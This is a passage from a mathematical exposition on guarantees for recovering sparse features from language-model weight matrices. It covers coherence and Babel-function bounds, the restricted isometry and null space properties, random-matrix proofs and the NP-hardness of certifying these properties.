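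| d | Lowest μ allowed by the Welch bound | Largest k at that μ | Median μ of random directions | Largest k at that μ | Largest k from the spark of a random matrix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 768 | 0.0358 | 14 | 0.221 | 2 | 384 |
| 4,096 | 0.0150 | 33 | 0.097 | 5 | 2,048 |
| 12,288 | 0.0078 | 64 | 0.056 | 9 | 6,144 |

Random directions thus need very many dimensions for even a modest guarantee. For 10 active features out of 10,000, the median coherence of random directions falls below the required 1/19 only at about 11,600 dimensions, ten times the 1,160 that Vompa's high-probability formula gave for a one-step linear readout.

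### Why the guarantee grows only as the square root of d

When n is much larger than d, the Welch bound is close to 1/√d, so the guarantee is at most about ½(1 + √d). Doubling this limit takes about four times as many dimensions. The spark allows k to grow in proportion to d, so the square root must come from how the proof uses coherence.

In the proof for orthogonal matching pursuit, each of the k active columns contributes an error of up to μ to the inner product with an inactive column, and these errors are added as if they all had the same sign. Their total is kμ, which is at least k/√d and has to stay below about one half. Real errors usually have mixed signs and partly cancel. If the signs are random, the sum of k errors of size 1/√d is typically only about √(k/d), which stays small until k is a fixed fraction of d.

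*OCP* (2026), a paper on a greedy selection method, makes this comparison for random directions. At least one column in the support has a correlation with the residual of order 1/√k times the residual's length or more. A column outside the support is independent of the residual, so its correlation is typically of order 1/√d times that length. The active column therefore has the larger correlation as long as k is well below d. After allowing for the many inactive columns, recovery succeeds with high probability for k of order d / ln n, which is 71 for GPT-2's dimensions before any constant factor. The independence holds because the support does not depend on the random columns. A uniform guarantee cannot rely on this independence, because it must also cover the worst support for the matrix that was drawn.

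Kümmerle and Mixon prove that the absolute values of the cosines, without their signs, can certify the restricted isometry property for k up to roughly d^(2/3), but no further when n is much larger than d. Researchers had long believed that a proof must use the signs to do better than √d. Kümmerle and Mixon quote an earlier statement that the standard estimate, which adds up absolute values, seems to be the best one available from absolute values alone.

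Their method adds up the small cosines as before. For the large ones, it draws a graph that links two columns if their cosine is large, and uses the fact that no small group of columns contains many links. The matrix they construct has some cosines of order d^(−1/3), far above the Welch bound, while the rest are of order d^(−2/3), far below it. So a few large cosines can be harmless if they are spread out well, and the matrix with the lowest coherence need not have the strongest guarantee. This is of limited direct use for a trained matrix, whose cosines nobody has arranged in this way, but it is a reason to keep the whole distribution of cosines and not only its maximum.

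### The Babel function

The Babel function, which Tropp calls cumulative coherence, takes more of the distribution into account. For a number m, it is the largest total absolute cosine between one column and any m others:

μ₁(m) = max over i of the sum of the m largest values of |wᵢ · wⱼ| with j ≠ i.

You can compute μ₁(m) by sorting each column's absolute cosines from largest to smallest, adding up the first m, and taking the largest total over all columns. Running totals give the result for every m at once. The block procedure makes this easy because each block contains all the cosines of its 1,000 columns. When m = 1, μ₁(m) equals μ, and it is at most mμ for every m.

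Tropp proves that both basis pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit recover every k-sparse vector if

μ₁(k − 1) + μ₁(k) < 1.

Replacing μ₁(m) with its upper limit mμ gives (2k − 1)μ < 1, so this test passes whenever the coherence test does.

It can also pass when the coherence test fails. Suppose a dictionary in 1,024 dimensions consists of the 1,024 coordinate directions and the 1,024 columns of a Hadamard matrix, scaled to be orthogonal with entries ±1/32. Two columns from the same basis are orthogonal, and two from different bases have an absolute cosine of 1/32, so the coherence is 1/32 and the guarantee is k = 16. Now suppose we replace the first coordinate direction with a vector that lies in the plane of that direction and the first Hadamard column and has a cosine of 0.4 with that column. All other absolute cosines remain at most 1/32, but this one pair among about two million raises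 the coherence to 0.4 and lowers the coherence guarantee to k = 1.

The Babel function of the new dictionary is μ₁(m) = 0.4 + (m − 1)/32 for the relevant values of m. For k = 4, μ₁(3) + μ₁(4) = 0.4625 + 0.49375 ≈ 0.956, which is below 1, so the test passes. For k = 5 the sum is about 1.019, so it fails. The guaranteed sparsity rises from 1 to 4. Tropp gives a more extreme example, an infinite sequence of columns in which the cosine between columns i and j is (1/5)^|i−j|. The coherence is 1/5, which alone guarantees recovery only up to k = 2. But a column's cosines with all the others add up to at most 2 × (1/5 + 1/25 + …) = 1/2, so the Babel function test passes for every finite k.

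The improvement disappears if similar columns come in clusters. Suppose a dictionary contains three columns with pairwise cosines of 0.4, perhaps for the same word with a capital letter, with a leading space and without either. Then μ₁(1) = 0.4 and μ₁(2) is at least 0.8, so their sum is at least 1.2 and recovery is again guaranteed only for k = 1. A single pair of columns with a cosine of 0.5 or higher has the same effect, because both terms in Tropp's condition are at least μ when k ≥ 2.

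The ceiling from the Welch bound also applies here. Kümmerle and Mixon cite a result of Schnass and Vandergheynst that μ₁(m) is at least m times the Welch bound as long as m² < n − 1. For a 768 × 50,257 matrix this covers every m up to 224, so Tropp's condition can't hold for k = 15 either. Checking the condition therefore requires storing only the 14 largest cosines of each column.

### Checking a single support

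Recovery may still succeed when a cluster of columns fails the Babel test. Tropp derives the test from a more precise condition on a single support S. If each column outside S is approximated by least squares using the columns in S, and the absolute values of the coefficients sum to less than 1 for every such column, both methods recover every vector whose support is S. Tropp uses the Babel function only to bound this sum, by μ₁(k)/(1 − μ₁(k − 1)), when the support is unknown.

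For the three columns with pairwise cosines of 0.4, let S contain columns 1 and 2. The least-squares coefficients for column 3 are both 0.4/1.4 = 0.286, and their sum is 0.571. The condition therefore holds if the corresponding total is also below 1 for every column outside the cluster. In general, if the columns of a cluster all have the same positive pairwise cosine c and are orthogonal to every other column, the total for an inactive column in the cluster is kc/(1 + (k − 1)c), where k is the number of active columns in the cluster. This is less than 1 for every c below 1, so even a cluster with c = 0.95 does not cause either method to fail when h is exact.

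Whether the condition holds depends on the signs of the cosines. Suppose columns 1 and 2 have a cosine of −0.4 with each other, and column 3 has a cosine of 0.4 with both. The coefficients for column 3 are now 0.4/0.6 = 0.667 each, so they total 1.33 and the condition fails. With h = w₁ + w₂, the inner product of h with columns 1 and 2 is 0.6, but with column 3 it is 0.8, so orthogonal matching pursuit selects an inactive column first. The absolute cosines are the same in both cases, so neither the coherence nor the Babel function distinguishes them.

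Tropp shows that if all k-sparse representations are unique and the condition fails for S, some combination of the columns in S makes orthogonal matching pursuit select a wrong column in its first step. Basis pursuit may still succeed. Checking one support requires solving one small least-squares problem for each remaining column. This is quick for a given set of ten tokens, but there are far too many sets to check them all.

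### Noise

So far h has been exactly Wa. An activation is at best approximately sparse, so a more useful model is h = Wa + z, where z is an error vector of length at most ε, such as a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error.

Exact recovery can't then be expected. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006) proved in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* that if the true vector is sparse enough, the error in the recovered vector is at most a constant multiple of ε. The table gives the conditions for three methods as Bruckstein and colleagues state them, rearranged for unit columns. The error is the length of the difference between the recovered and true vectors, and a_min is the smallest absolute value among the active coefficients.

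| Method | Condition | Largest possible error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparsest vector that reproduces h to within ε | (2k − 1)μ < 1 | 2ε / √(1 − (2k − 1)μ) |
| Basis pursuit with tolerance ε | (4k − 1)μ < 1 | 2ε / √(1 − (4k − 1)μ) |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit, stopped when the residual is at most ε | (2k − 1)μ < 1 − 2ε/a_min | ε / √(1 − (k − 1)μ) |

The condition for basis pursuit allows about half as many active features as before. At the Welch bound for GPT-2's dimensions, the limit falls from 14 active features to 7, and the error with 7 can be as large as 11ε. For random directions with a coherence of 0.221, the limit falls from 2 to 1, with an error of at most 3.4ε.

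Orthogonal matching pursuit keeps the old limit if the noise is small compared with the smallest active coefficient. The earlier proof shows why. Noise of length ε can change the inner product of h with any unit column by up to ε. It can lower the value for the active column and raise it for an inactive one, so the gap between them has to exceed 2ε. Under this condition, the method recovers the correct support, which the error bounds for the other two methods don't guarantee. However, Donoho and colleagues prove that basis pursuit selects only columns in the true support, though it may miss some, if one deliberately overstates the noise level by a large enough factor.

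With random directions at μ = 0.221, the guarantee requires the smallest coefficient to be at least 2.6 times ε for one active feature and 5.9 times ε for two. Suppose an autoencoder's reconstruction misses 10% of the squared length of h, and the error is orthogonal to the reconstruction. If one feature is active with value 1, ε is 0.33, just under the limit of 0.39. If two features with nearly orthogonal directions are active, each with value 1, ε is 0.47 and the limit is 0.17, so the guarantee fails at k = 2 even though many people would consider the reconstruction good.

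These conditions allow for the worst z of a given length, one that points straight at an inactive column. Random noise is much less harmful. Gaussian noise with a typical length of ε in 768 dimensions has an inner product of about 0.036ε with any given unit column, and the probability that its inner products with 50,257 such columns all stay below 0.2ε is more than 99%. *Coherence-Based Performance Guarantees for Estimating a Sparse Vector Under Random Noise* (2009) derives stronger guarantees for random noise, also from the coherence alone. However, an autoencoder's reconstruction error need not resemble random noise. If the dictionary lacks a feature that is active in the input, the error contains that feature's direction, which may lie close to one of the columns.

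Donoho and colleagues also ran both methods on synthetic examples and found that they typically behaved far better than the bounds require.

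## The restricted isometry property and what it guarantees

The restricted isometry property (RIP) concerns groups of k columns, whereas coherence depends only on pairs. RIP can therefore account for cancellation between cosines, which the coherence bounds ignore. For random matrices, this raises the guaranteed sparsity from order √d to almost order d, but no comparable theorem covers trained matrices.

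### The isometry constant

Write ‖a‖ for the length of a vector and ‖a‖₁ for the sum of its absolute values. The restricted isometry constant δ_k is the smallest number for which

(1 − δ_k)‖a‖² ≤ ‖Wa‖² ≤ (1 + δ_k)‖a‖²

holds for every k-sparse vector a. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, introduced this constant. A matrix has the RIP of order k if δ_k is below 1, though most theorems need it to be smaller.

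The definition is equivalent to a bound on eigenvalues. Let S be a set of k positions and W_S the matrix of the corresponding k columns of W. If a has length 1 and is zero outside S, then ‖Wa‖² lies between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the k × k Gram matrix W_SᵀW_S, and each bound is attained for some a. So δ_k is the smallest number for which every eigenvalue of every such Gram matrix lies between 1 − δ_k and 1 + δ_k. For two unit columns with cosine c, the eigenvalues are 1 − c and 1 + c, which is why δ₂ equals the coherence. δ_k never decreases as k increases. In the pentagon, δ₂ is 0.809. Vectors 1, 3 and 4 have a Gram matrix with eigenvalues 0, 0.691 and 2.309, so δ₃ is at least 1.309.

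Scaling columns to unit length doesn't always give the smallest isometry constant. Four unit columns with pairwise cosines of 0.3 have a Gram matrix with eigenvalues of 0.7 and 1.9. If the eigenvalues for every other set of four columns fall within this range, δ₄ is 0.9. Dividing the whole matrix by √1.3 changes the eigenvalues to 0.54 and 1.46 and lowers δ₄ to 0.46, but basis pursuit still returns the same support. If the smallest and largest eigenvalues are α and β, the best overall scaling gives a constant of (β − α)/(β + α), according to the textbook chapter *Introduction to Compressed Sensing*. Isometry constants reported for weight matrices should therefore use this scaling, especially if the columns share a component.

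If δ_2k is below 1, k-sparse vectors are unique. Suppose a and a′ are both k-sparse and Wa = Wa′. Their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries, so

0 = ‖W(a − a′)‖² ≥ (1 − δ_2k)‖a − a′‖²,

and a = a′. With the best overall scaling, the condition δ_2k < 1 is equivalent to spark(W) > 2k. The size of δ_2k adds the margin that the spark lacks. For two unit columns with a cosine of 0.9999, δ₂ is 0.9999 and the columns are only 0.014 apart.

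Any algorithm that tolerates noise needs the lower half of the inequality. Suppose an algorithm recovers every k-sparse vector with an error of at most C times the length of the noise. The midpoint between Wa and Wa′ could come from either activation with noise of length ½‖W(a − a′)‖, and the algorithm returns the same answer in both cases. That answer is within (C/2)‖W(a − a′)‖ of both a and a′, so ‖a − a′‖ ≤ C‖W(a − a′)‖. For the two columns with a cosine of 0.9999, C must be at least 100.

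### The null space property

Basis pursuit can fail to find the sparse vector even when that vector is unique. It recovers every k-sparse vector if and only if W has the null space property of order k, meaning that for every nonzero v with Wv = 0, the k largest absolute values in v add up to less than half of ‖v‖₁.

The earlier coherence proof for basis pursuit shows why this property is sufficient. The proof used coherence only to establish the property, which then implies that any other solution a + v has a larger sum of absolute values than a.

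The property is also necessary. If it fails, some nonzero v with Wv = 0 has at least half of its ℓ₁ norm on a set S of k positions. Let a equal v on S and zero elsewhere, and let b equal −v outside S and zero on S. Then Wa = Wb and ‖b‖₁ ≤ ‖a‖₁, so basis pursuit is not guaranteed to recover the k-sparse vector a.

The pentagon has the property for k = 1 but not for k = 2. Because w₂ + w₅ = 0.618 w₁, the matrix sends v = (0.618, −1, 0, 0, −1) to zero. The entries of v sum to 2.618 in absolute value, of which the largest entry accounts for 1 and the two largest account for 2. Basis pursuit fails on w₂ + w₅ because of v.

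*Introduction to Compressed Sensing* uses a variant for vectors that are only approximately sparse. It requires the length of any k entries of v to be at most a constant times the sum of the absolute values of the other entries, divided by √k. W must satisfy this variant at order 2k for any algorithm, not just basis pursuit, to recover every vector with an error proportional to the sum of the absolute values of all but its k largest entries, divided by √k.

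### How small the isometry constant must be

Candes and Tao's first condition for basis pursuit involved three orders at once. It holds whenever δ_k + δ_2k + δ_3k < 1. Candès simplified it in *The restricted isometry property and its implications for compressed sensing* (2008) to

δ_2k < √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414.

The derivation of this number starts from the fact that |Wx · Wy| ≤ δ_2k‖x‖‖y‖ if x and y are k-sparse with no nonzero positions in common. For unit x and y, this holds because Wx · Wy is a quarter of the difference between ‖W(x + y)‖² and ‖W(x − y)‖², and both squared norms lie between 2(1 − δ_2k) and 2(1 + δ_2k).

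Now take a nonzero v with Wv = 0 and sort its entries by absolute value. Let v₀ hold the k largest entries, v₁ the next k, and so on. Since Wv = 0, W(v₀ + v₁) equals −W(v₂ + v₃ + …). Taking the inner product of both sides with W(v₀ + v₁) gives

(1 − δ_2k)‖v₀ + v₁‖ ≤ √2 δ_2k (‖v₂‖ + ‖v₃‖ + …).

Every entry of a block is at most the average absolute value in the block before it, so ‖v₂‖ ≤ ‖v₁‖₁/√k, ‖v₃‖ ≤ ‖v₂‖₁/√k, and so on. The lengths on the right therefore add up to at most ‖v − v₀‖₁/√k. On the left, ‖v₀ + v₁‖ is at least ‖v₀‖₁/√k. Hence

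‖v₀‖₁ ≤ (√2 δ_2k/(1 − δ_2k)) ‖v − v₀‖₁.

The factor in front is below 1 exactly when δ_2k < √2 − 1, and then v satisfies the null space property.

Later proofs raised the limit to 0.472, 0.497, 0.5 and 0.625. Cai and Zhang (2013), in *Sparse Representation of a Polytope and Recovery of Sparse Signals*, reached

δ_2k < 1/√2 ≈ 0.707.

They wrote the small entries of v as a weighted average of sparse vectors, which gives a tighter bound than cutting them into blocks. Their theorem also shows that δ_tk < √((t − 1)/t) is enough for any t ≥ 4/3. For smaller t they conjectured a limit of t/(4 − t), which at t = 1 agrees with the known limit of 1/3 for δ_k. According to *Truncated Sparse Approximation Property and Truncated $q$-Norm Minimization* (2018), Zhang and Li have since settled the conjecture.

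Cai and Zhang's limit of 1/√2 is sharp, meaning that no larger limit would guarantee recovery for all matrices and all k. For any ε > 0 and any k ≥ 5/ε, they construct a matrix with δ_2k below 1/√2 + ε for which basis pursuit fails on some k-sparse vector. With k = 100, the construction starts from a vector v with 100 entries of 1, 241 entries of −0.414 and zeros elsewhere. The matrix removes the component along v from its input and multiplies the rest by a constant. Its δ₂₀₀ is 0.708. The first 100 entries of v sum to 100 and the absolute values of the others sum to 99.8, so the null space property narrowly fails.

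Basis pursuit can succeed even when a matrix's isometry constant is above the sharp limit, so a large constant in a trained matrix does not prove that recovery fails. The pentagon's δ₂ of 0.809 is too large for Cai and Zhang's theorem at k = 1, yet basis pursuit recovers every 1-sparse vector because the coherence is below 1. Basis pursuit also succeeds on Cahill and colleagues' matrices, although no invertible transformation gives them a good isometry constant. Zhang (2008) avoided the problem by analysing basis pursuit without the RIP.

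### Noise and small coefficients

Few real coefficient vectors are exactly sparse. A sparse autoencoder's decoder, for instance, may face activations with a few strong features and a long tail of weak ones. Let a_k be the vector a with all but its k largest entries set to zero. Suppose h = Wa + z with ‖z‖ ≤ ε, and let basis pursuit choose the vector with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that reproduce h to within ε. Candès and Wakin (2008), in *An Introduction To Compressive Sampling*, give the error of the result â in the form

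‖â − a‖ ≤ C₀ ‖a − a_k‖₁/√k + C₁ε.

The first term comes from the entries of a that a k-sparse approximation leaves out, and is zero if a is k-sparse. The second comes from the noise. The constants depend only on δ_2k, and Cai and Zhang's theorem gives the following values.

| δ_2k | C₀ | C₁ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 7.6 | 11.8 |
| 0.7 | 155 | 367 |

A matrix that barely passes the exact recovery test thus has almost no useful guarantee with noise.

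Only the constant in the noise term could be improved, because even least squares with the support known in advance has a worst-case error of at least ε/√(1 + δ_2k).

The first term can be large even if the omitted entries are tiny. Suppose ten features have value 1 and a thousand have value 0.01. The thousand small entries together have a length of only 0.32, but their absolute values add up to 10. With k = 10 and δ₂₀ = 0.25, the first term is 3.8 × 10/√10 ≈ 12, while a has a length of 3.2, so the bound gives no useful guarantee about the ten strong features.

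A bound based on the length of the omitted part, 0.32, would be much better, but *Introduction to Compressed Sensing* shows that it is impractical to guarantee for every a. Keeping the error to at most C times that length would require d to exceed (1 − √(1 − 1/C²))n, which is 6,733 dimensions for C = 2 and GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. The better bound does hold with high probability if one fixes a first and then draws W at random, but this result doesn't cover trained weights, which aren't drawn at random after the features are fixed.

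### From coherence to isometry constants

For unit columns, coherence gives an upper limit on every isometry constant through Gershgorin's theorem, which says that each eigenvalue of a matrix lies close to one of its diagonal entries. Let λ be an eigenvalue of the Gram matrix of k columns, with eigenvector x, and let xᵢ be the entry of x with the largest absolute value. Row i of the eigenvalue equation is

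(λ − 1)xᵢ = sum over j ≠ i of (wᵢ · wⱼ)xⱼ.

The sum has k − 1 terms, each at most μ|xᵢ| in absolute value. Dividing by |xᵢ| gives |λ − 1| ≤ (k − 1)μ. This holds for every eigenvalue of every group of k columns, so

δ_k ≤ (k − 1)μ.

The same argument with the Babel function gives δ_k ≤ μ₁(k − 1).

Combined with Cai and Zhang's theorem, this guarantees recovery if (2k − 1)μ < 1/√2. For exact h, this condition is stricter than the direct coherence test, (2k − 1)μ < 1. At the Welch bound for GPT-2's dimensions, it covers 10 active features instead of 14. With noise, however, it covers more features than the earlier coherence condition for basis pursuit, which covered at most 7. Its error bound for 7 features is 10ε, compared with 11ε under the earlier condition, but rises to 97ε for 10 features.

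Because of the Welch bound, this route can't certify more than about 0.35√d active features in a large dictionary. For some matrices this square-root limit is real and not just a weakness of the proof. *The road to deterministic matrices with the restricted isometry property* (Bandeira, Fickus and colleagues, 2012) describes Steiner frames, a family of equiangular tight frames whose coherence is as low as the Welch bound allows but whose spark is at most about √(2d). Its 6 × 16 example has a coherence of 1/3 and four linearly dependent columns, whereas a random matrix with six rows would have a spark of 7. The lowest possible coherence therefore doesn't ensure good isometry constants at higher orders.

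### Explicit matrices beyond the square root

Mathematicians have long looked for explicit matrices that provably have the RIP beyond order √d. *Explicit Matrices with the Restricted Isometry Property* (2014) recounts how the failure of coherence proofs led Terence Tao to pose this as an open problem. Bourgain, Dilworth and colleagues gave the first solution in *Explicit constructions of RIP matrices and related problems* (2010). The columns of their matrices come from the family described earlier, with entries exp(2πi(ax² + bx)/p)/√p and carefully chosen values of a and b.

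Their proof keeps the cancellation between cosines by working with sums of columns. It takes two disjoint sets of columns, adds up each set, and uses number theory to bound the inner product of the two sums. If this inner product is small for all such sets, and no single cosine between two columns is too large, then the RIP follows for arbitrary coefficients, with some loss in the constant.

The gain over √d was tiny. Ford, Kutzarova and Shakan (2021), in *Explicit RIP matrices*, state the guaranteed order as a constant times d^(1/2 + ε/4), with ε about 2 × 10⁻²² for the original construction. Better results in number theory let them raise ε to 3.26 × 10⁻⁷. Even then, at d = 12,288, the extra factor d^(ε/4) exceeds 1 by less than one part in a million. These explicit matrices are also barely wider than they are tall, whereas GPT-2's embedding matrix has 65 columns for every row. Bandeira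 and colleagues showed that the same proof technique certifies much higher orders for random matrices, so the technique doesn't explain the small gain.

As of May 2022, Ford and colleagues knew of no other explicit matrices with the restricted isometry property at sparsity levels beyond order √d. Kümmerle and Mixon's 2026 construction has since raised the exponent on d from just above 1/2 to nearly 2/3.

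### Why random matrices have the property

Random matrices do much better, with d of order k ln(n/k). Baraniuk, Davenport and colleagues (2008) prove this in three steps in *A Simple Proof of the Restricted Isometry Property for Random Matrices*. Let the entries of W be independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/d.

Start with one fixed vector a of length 1. Each entry of Wa is then an independent Gaussian number with variance 1/d, so ‖Wa‖² is an average of d independent squares, with mean 1. The probability that it misses 1 by at least ε is at most

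2 exp(−d(ε²/4 − ε³/6)).

For d = 768 and ε = 0.35, this is about 3 × 10⁻⁸.

Next, fix a support of size k and consider all unit vectors on it. There are infinitely many, so the probabilities cannot simply be added up. But a finite set of at most (12/δ)^k unit vectors, called a net, comes within δ/4 of every one of them. Apply the first step to each vector in the net with ε = δ/2 and add the failure probabilities. If W nearly preserves the length of every vector in the net, it does so for all the others too. To see this, let 1 + A be the greatest factor by which W stretches any vector on the support. Each unit vector x is a net vector q plus a remainder of length at most δ/4, so

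‖Wx‖ ≤ ‖Wq‖ + ‖W(x − q)‖ ≤ 1 + δ/2 + (1 + A)δ/4.

The right-hand side therefore limits 1 + A as well, which gives A ≤ δ. A similar step gives the lower limit. (These limits are for lengths. To get them for squared lengths, one starts with a smaller δ.)

Finally, there are at most (en/k)^k supports of size k, where e is 2.718. Adding the failure probabilities over all of them gives a total of at most

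2 exp(−c d + k[ln(en/k) + ln(12/δ)]),

where c depends only on δ. The first term in the exponent wins if d is at least a large enough multiple of k ln(n/k), and the probability of failure is then exponentially small in d. Recovery needs the RIP of order 2k, which changes only the constant. *Introduction to Compressed Sensing* gives a matching lower limit: any matrix with δ_2k ≤ 1/2 must have d ≥ 0.28 k ln(n/k).

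The constants from the proof are poor. Cai and Zhang estimate that their condition on δ_2k needs about 83.7 k ln(n/k) dimensions. That is 906 for a single active feature out of 50,257, more than GPT-2 small has. Their full formula, which also accounts for the net, gives k = 3 for d = 4,096 and k = 12 for d = 12,288. The coherence of random directions already guaranteed k = 5 and k = 9. So at the sizes of real language models, the better growth rate is only beginning to give a stronger guarantee.

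Candes and Tao found an even wider gap between theory and experiment. For random matrices with half as many rows as columns, their theorem guaranteed recovery when up to 0.023% of a vector's entries were nonzero. In their experiments, basis pursuit succeeded up to about 17%. Part of the gap arises because the theorem covers all vectors while the experiments tested particular ones, but a gap this large also reflects loose estimates in the proof.

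### Where the argument fails for trained weights

The first step of the proof fails for trained weights because it fixes a vector and then draws W at random, with independent entries. A matrix initialised with independent Gaussian entries meets this assumption at first, but training adjusts all the columns together, on the same text that determines which tokens and features occur together. After training, W is one fixed matrix, so there is no random draw to which the single-vector bound could apply. The net and the count of supports don't depend on how W arose, and adding up failure probabilities doesn't require independence.

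If two unit columns of W have a cosine of 0.9, the vector with entries 1 and −1 at their positions and zeros elsewhere has squared length 2, but W maps it to a vector with squared length 0.2, a relative error of 0.9. For a fixed vector and a random matrix with 768 rows, the probability of an error this large is below 2 × 10⁻²⁷. If GPT-2's token columns were random, the probability of such an error in any of their 1.26 billion pairs would be below 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. In a trained matrix, two spellings of the same word could be such a pair.

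A guarantee that a trained matrix satisfies the RIP must be based on that matrix's own columns, and computing δ_k directly requires checking every group of k columns. One could instead fit a random model to the mean and covariance of the columns and prove the RIP for typical draws from it, but the trained matrix could still contain a few nearly dependent columns that the model almost never produces.

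## Certifying or refuting restricted isometry for a given matrix

One group of columns whose Gram matrix has an eigenvalue too far from 1 is enough to refute the RIP for a trained matrix, so refutation is often easy. A proof has to cover every group, and there are usually far too many to list. The known fast methods of proof work only for sparsities up to order √d.

### Refutation by a few columns

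Because δ₂ equals the coherence μ for unit columns and isometry constants never decrease with the order, δ_2k ≥ μ for every k. A single pair of columns with an absolute cosine above 0.707 therefore violates Cai and Zhang's sharp condition, δ_2k < 1/√2, for every k at once, whatever the other 50,255 columns in GPT-2's vocabulary look like. Rescaling doesn't help. If the two columns have lengths p and q and cosine c, the best overall scaling gives the pair a constant of

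√(1 − 4p²q²(1 − c²)/(p² + q²)²),

which is smallest when p = q and then equals |c|. An invertible transformation T can help, because it changes the angle.

With such a pair, the theorem does not guarantee recovery, but recovery may still be possible. The earlier argument about two nearly parallel columns shows that at a cosine of 0.707, the worst-case recovery error is at least 1.85 times the noise, which is mild. At a cosine of 0.99, it is at least 10 times the noise.

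A larger group of columns can violate the condition even when no pair does. If m unit columns all have the same positive pairwise cosine c, their Gram matrix has eigenvalues 1 − c and 1 + (m − 1)c, and the smallest isometry constant that overall scaling can give them is mc/(2 + (m − 2)c). For five columns with pairwise cosines of 0.5, this constant is 0.714, so the condition fails for k ≥ 3. In the earlier example, one component accounts for 30% of every column's squared length. If every cosine there is exactly 0.3, the constant for any twelve columns is 0.72, and the condition fails for k ≥ 6.

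In that example the eigenvalues are 0.7 and 4.3, so the failure comes mostly from the large one. Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property*, note that the upper half of the RIP inequality often influences δ_k more, although the lower half matters more for sparse recovery. A small eigenvalue means two different sparse vectors produce nearly the same activation. A large one may only reflect a shared component, which whitening can shrink without changing the solutions. A refutation is more informative if it includes both eigenvalues.

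### The size of an exhaustive search

The condition for k = 2 applies to every group of four columns. With 50,257 tokens, there are about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ such groups. A cluster that checked a trillion per second would finish in about three days. For k = 3 there are 2.2 × 10²⁵ groups of six, and the same cluster would need about 700,000 years.

Koiran and Zouzias (2012), in *Hidden Cliques and the Certification of the Restricted Isometry Property*, found a way to stop at smaller groups. For unit columns and K ≥ m,

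δ_K ≤ δ_m (K − 1)/(m − 1).

To prove this, we write ‖Wa‖² − ‖a‖² as a sum of terms 2aᵢaⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ), one for each pair in a support of size K. We then sum the same expression over all subsets of the support of size m. Each pair occurs in C(K − 2, m − 2) subsets, and each position occurs in C(K − 1, m − 1). On each subset, the absolute value of the expression is at most δ_m times the squared norm of a restricted to that subset, so dividing the summed bound by C(K − 2, m − 2) leaves the factor (K − 1)/(m − 1). With m = 2, the formula is the coherence bound (K − 1)μ.

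Checking larger groups of columns raises the certified sparsity k for the dictionary of 1,024 coordinate directions and 1,024 Hadamard columns. Pairs give δ₂ = 1/32, and Cai and Zhang's condition then holds up to k = 11. The worst triples have one column from one basis and two from the other, which gives δ₃ = √2/32 and k = 16. There are only 1.4 billion triples, so the search takes seconds. Groups of four give δ₄ = 2/32 and k = 17, but there are about 730 billion of them to search.

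Koiran and Zouzias call this the lazy algorithm and analyse it for random matrices with entries of ±1. For groups of m columns, the order it certifies grows as √(md), apart from a logarithmic factor, so doubling the order requires groups four times as large. With groups of about √d columns, it reaches an order of roughly d^(3/4). For GPT-2's dimensions, each group would have 28 columns, and there are about 10¹⁰² such groups.

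### Hardness in the worst case

Whether a cleverer algorithm could avoid the enumeration is a question of computational complexity. In complexity theory, an algorithm is fast if its running time grows at most as a fixed power of the input's length. The class P contains the problems that fast algorithms can solve, and NP contains those whose proposed solutions a fast algorithm can check. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes whether P equals NP as the biggest open problem in mathematics.

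Tillmann and Pfetsch proved that computing the spark is NP-hard by reducing the clique problem to it. A clique is a set of vertices that are all joined to one another, and deciding whether a graph has a clique of a given size is NP-hard. To look for a clique of five vertices, they build a matrix with one column for each edge. Each column has a 1 in the rows of its edge's two endpoints. Four further rows contain powers of very large numbers, which prevent accidental dependencies. The ten edges of a five-vertex clique have only five endpoints among them, so their columns are nonzero in only nine rows and must be dependent. Any other set of at most ten columns is independent, so the spark is at most 10 exactly when the graph contains the clique.

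*Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard* (Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues, 2012) proves that it is NP-hard to decide, given a matrix, an order K and a number δ between 0 and 1, whether δ_K ≤ δ. The proof uses the hardness of computing the spark, the smallest number of linearly dependent columns. It starts from an integer matrix and divides it by a constant large enough that the scaled matrix stretches no vector, so only the lower bound in the RIP inequality needs checking. If some K columns are dependent, the matrix sends a nonzero K-sparse vector to zero, and the lower bound fails for every δ below 1. If no K columns are dependent, the Gram matrix of any K columns of the original matrix has a positive integer determinant, which is at least 1. Since the determinant is the product of the eigenvalues and none of them is enormous, the smallest cannot be extremely close to zero.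 One RIP query with a suitable δ therefore determines whether the spark is at most K.

That δ is extremely close to 1. For a matrix of GPT-2's shape with 8-bit entries, their formula gives 1 − 2^(−x), with x about 1.5 billion, whereas recovery theorems need δ below 0.707. Tillmann and Pfetsch, who found the same argument independently, stress this limitation. They also proved that computing δ_K remains NP-hard when the numbers in the matrix are all moderate in size, but the constants in that proof are far above 1.

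A matrix W has the null space property of order K if, for every nonzero vector v with Wv = 0, the absolute values of any K entries of v sum to less than half of ‖v‖₁. Tillmann and Pfetsch proved that computing the largest fraction of ‖v‖₁ that K entries can contribute is NP-hard, because this fraction equals 1 exactly when some K columns of W are linearly dependent, which is itself NP-hard to decide. They left open the complexity of deciding whether the fraction is below 1/2.

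Their theorems also show that deciding whether δ_K can be below 1 after suitable scaling is coNP-complete. If the answer is no, a list of dependent columns is a short proof, but short proofs cannot exist for every matrix where the answer is yes unless NP equals coNP.

*Computational Complexity of Certifying Restricted Isometry Property* (Natarajan and Wu, 2014) later showed that, for any δ > 0, it is hard to distinguish matrices that satisfy the RIP with constant δ from matrices that violate it even with constant 1 − δ. This result assumes that a problem about small, poorly connected parts of graphs is hard. *Approximately certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (Weed, 2017) then proved that the problem is NP-hard even if every input is guaranteed to be either RIP or far from it.

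NP-hardness does not imply that a problem takes exponential time. Claims of exponential running time usually rested on the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that a standard problem in logic takes exponential time. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) refers to an algorithm that has refuted this hypothesis. The theorems are also compatible with polynomial time when k is fixed, since exhaustive search then takes time n^(2k).

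### Hardness for typical matrices

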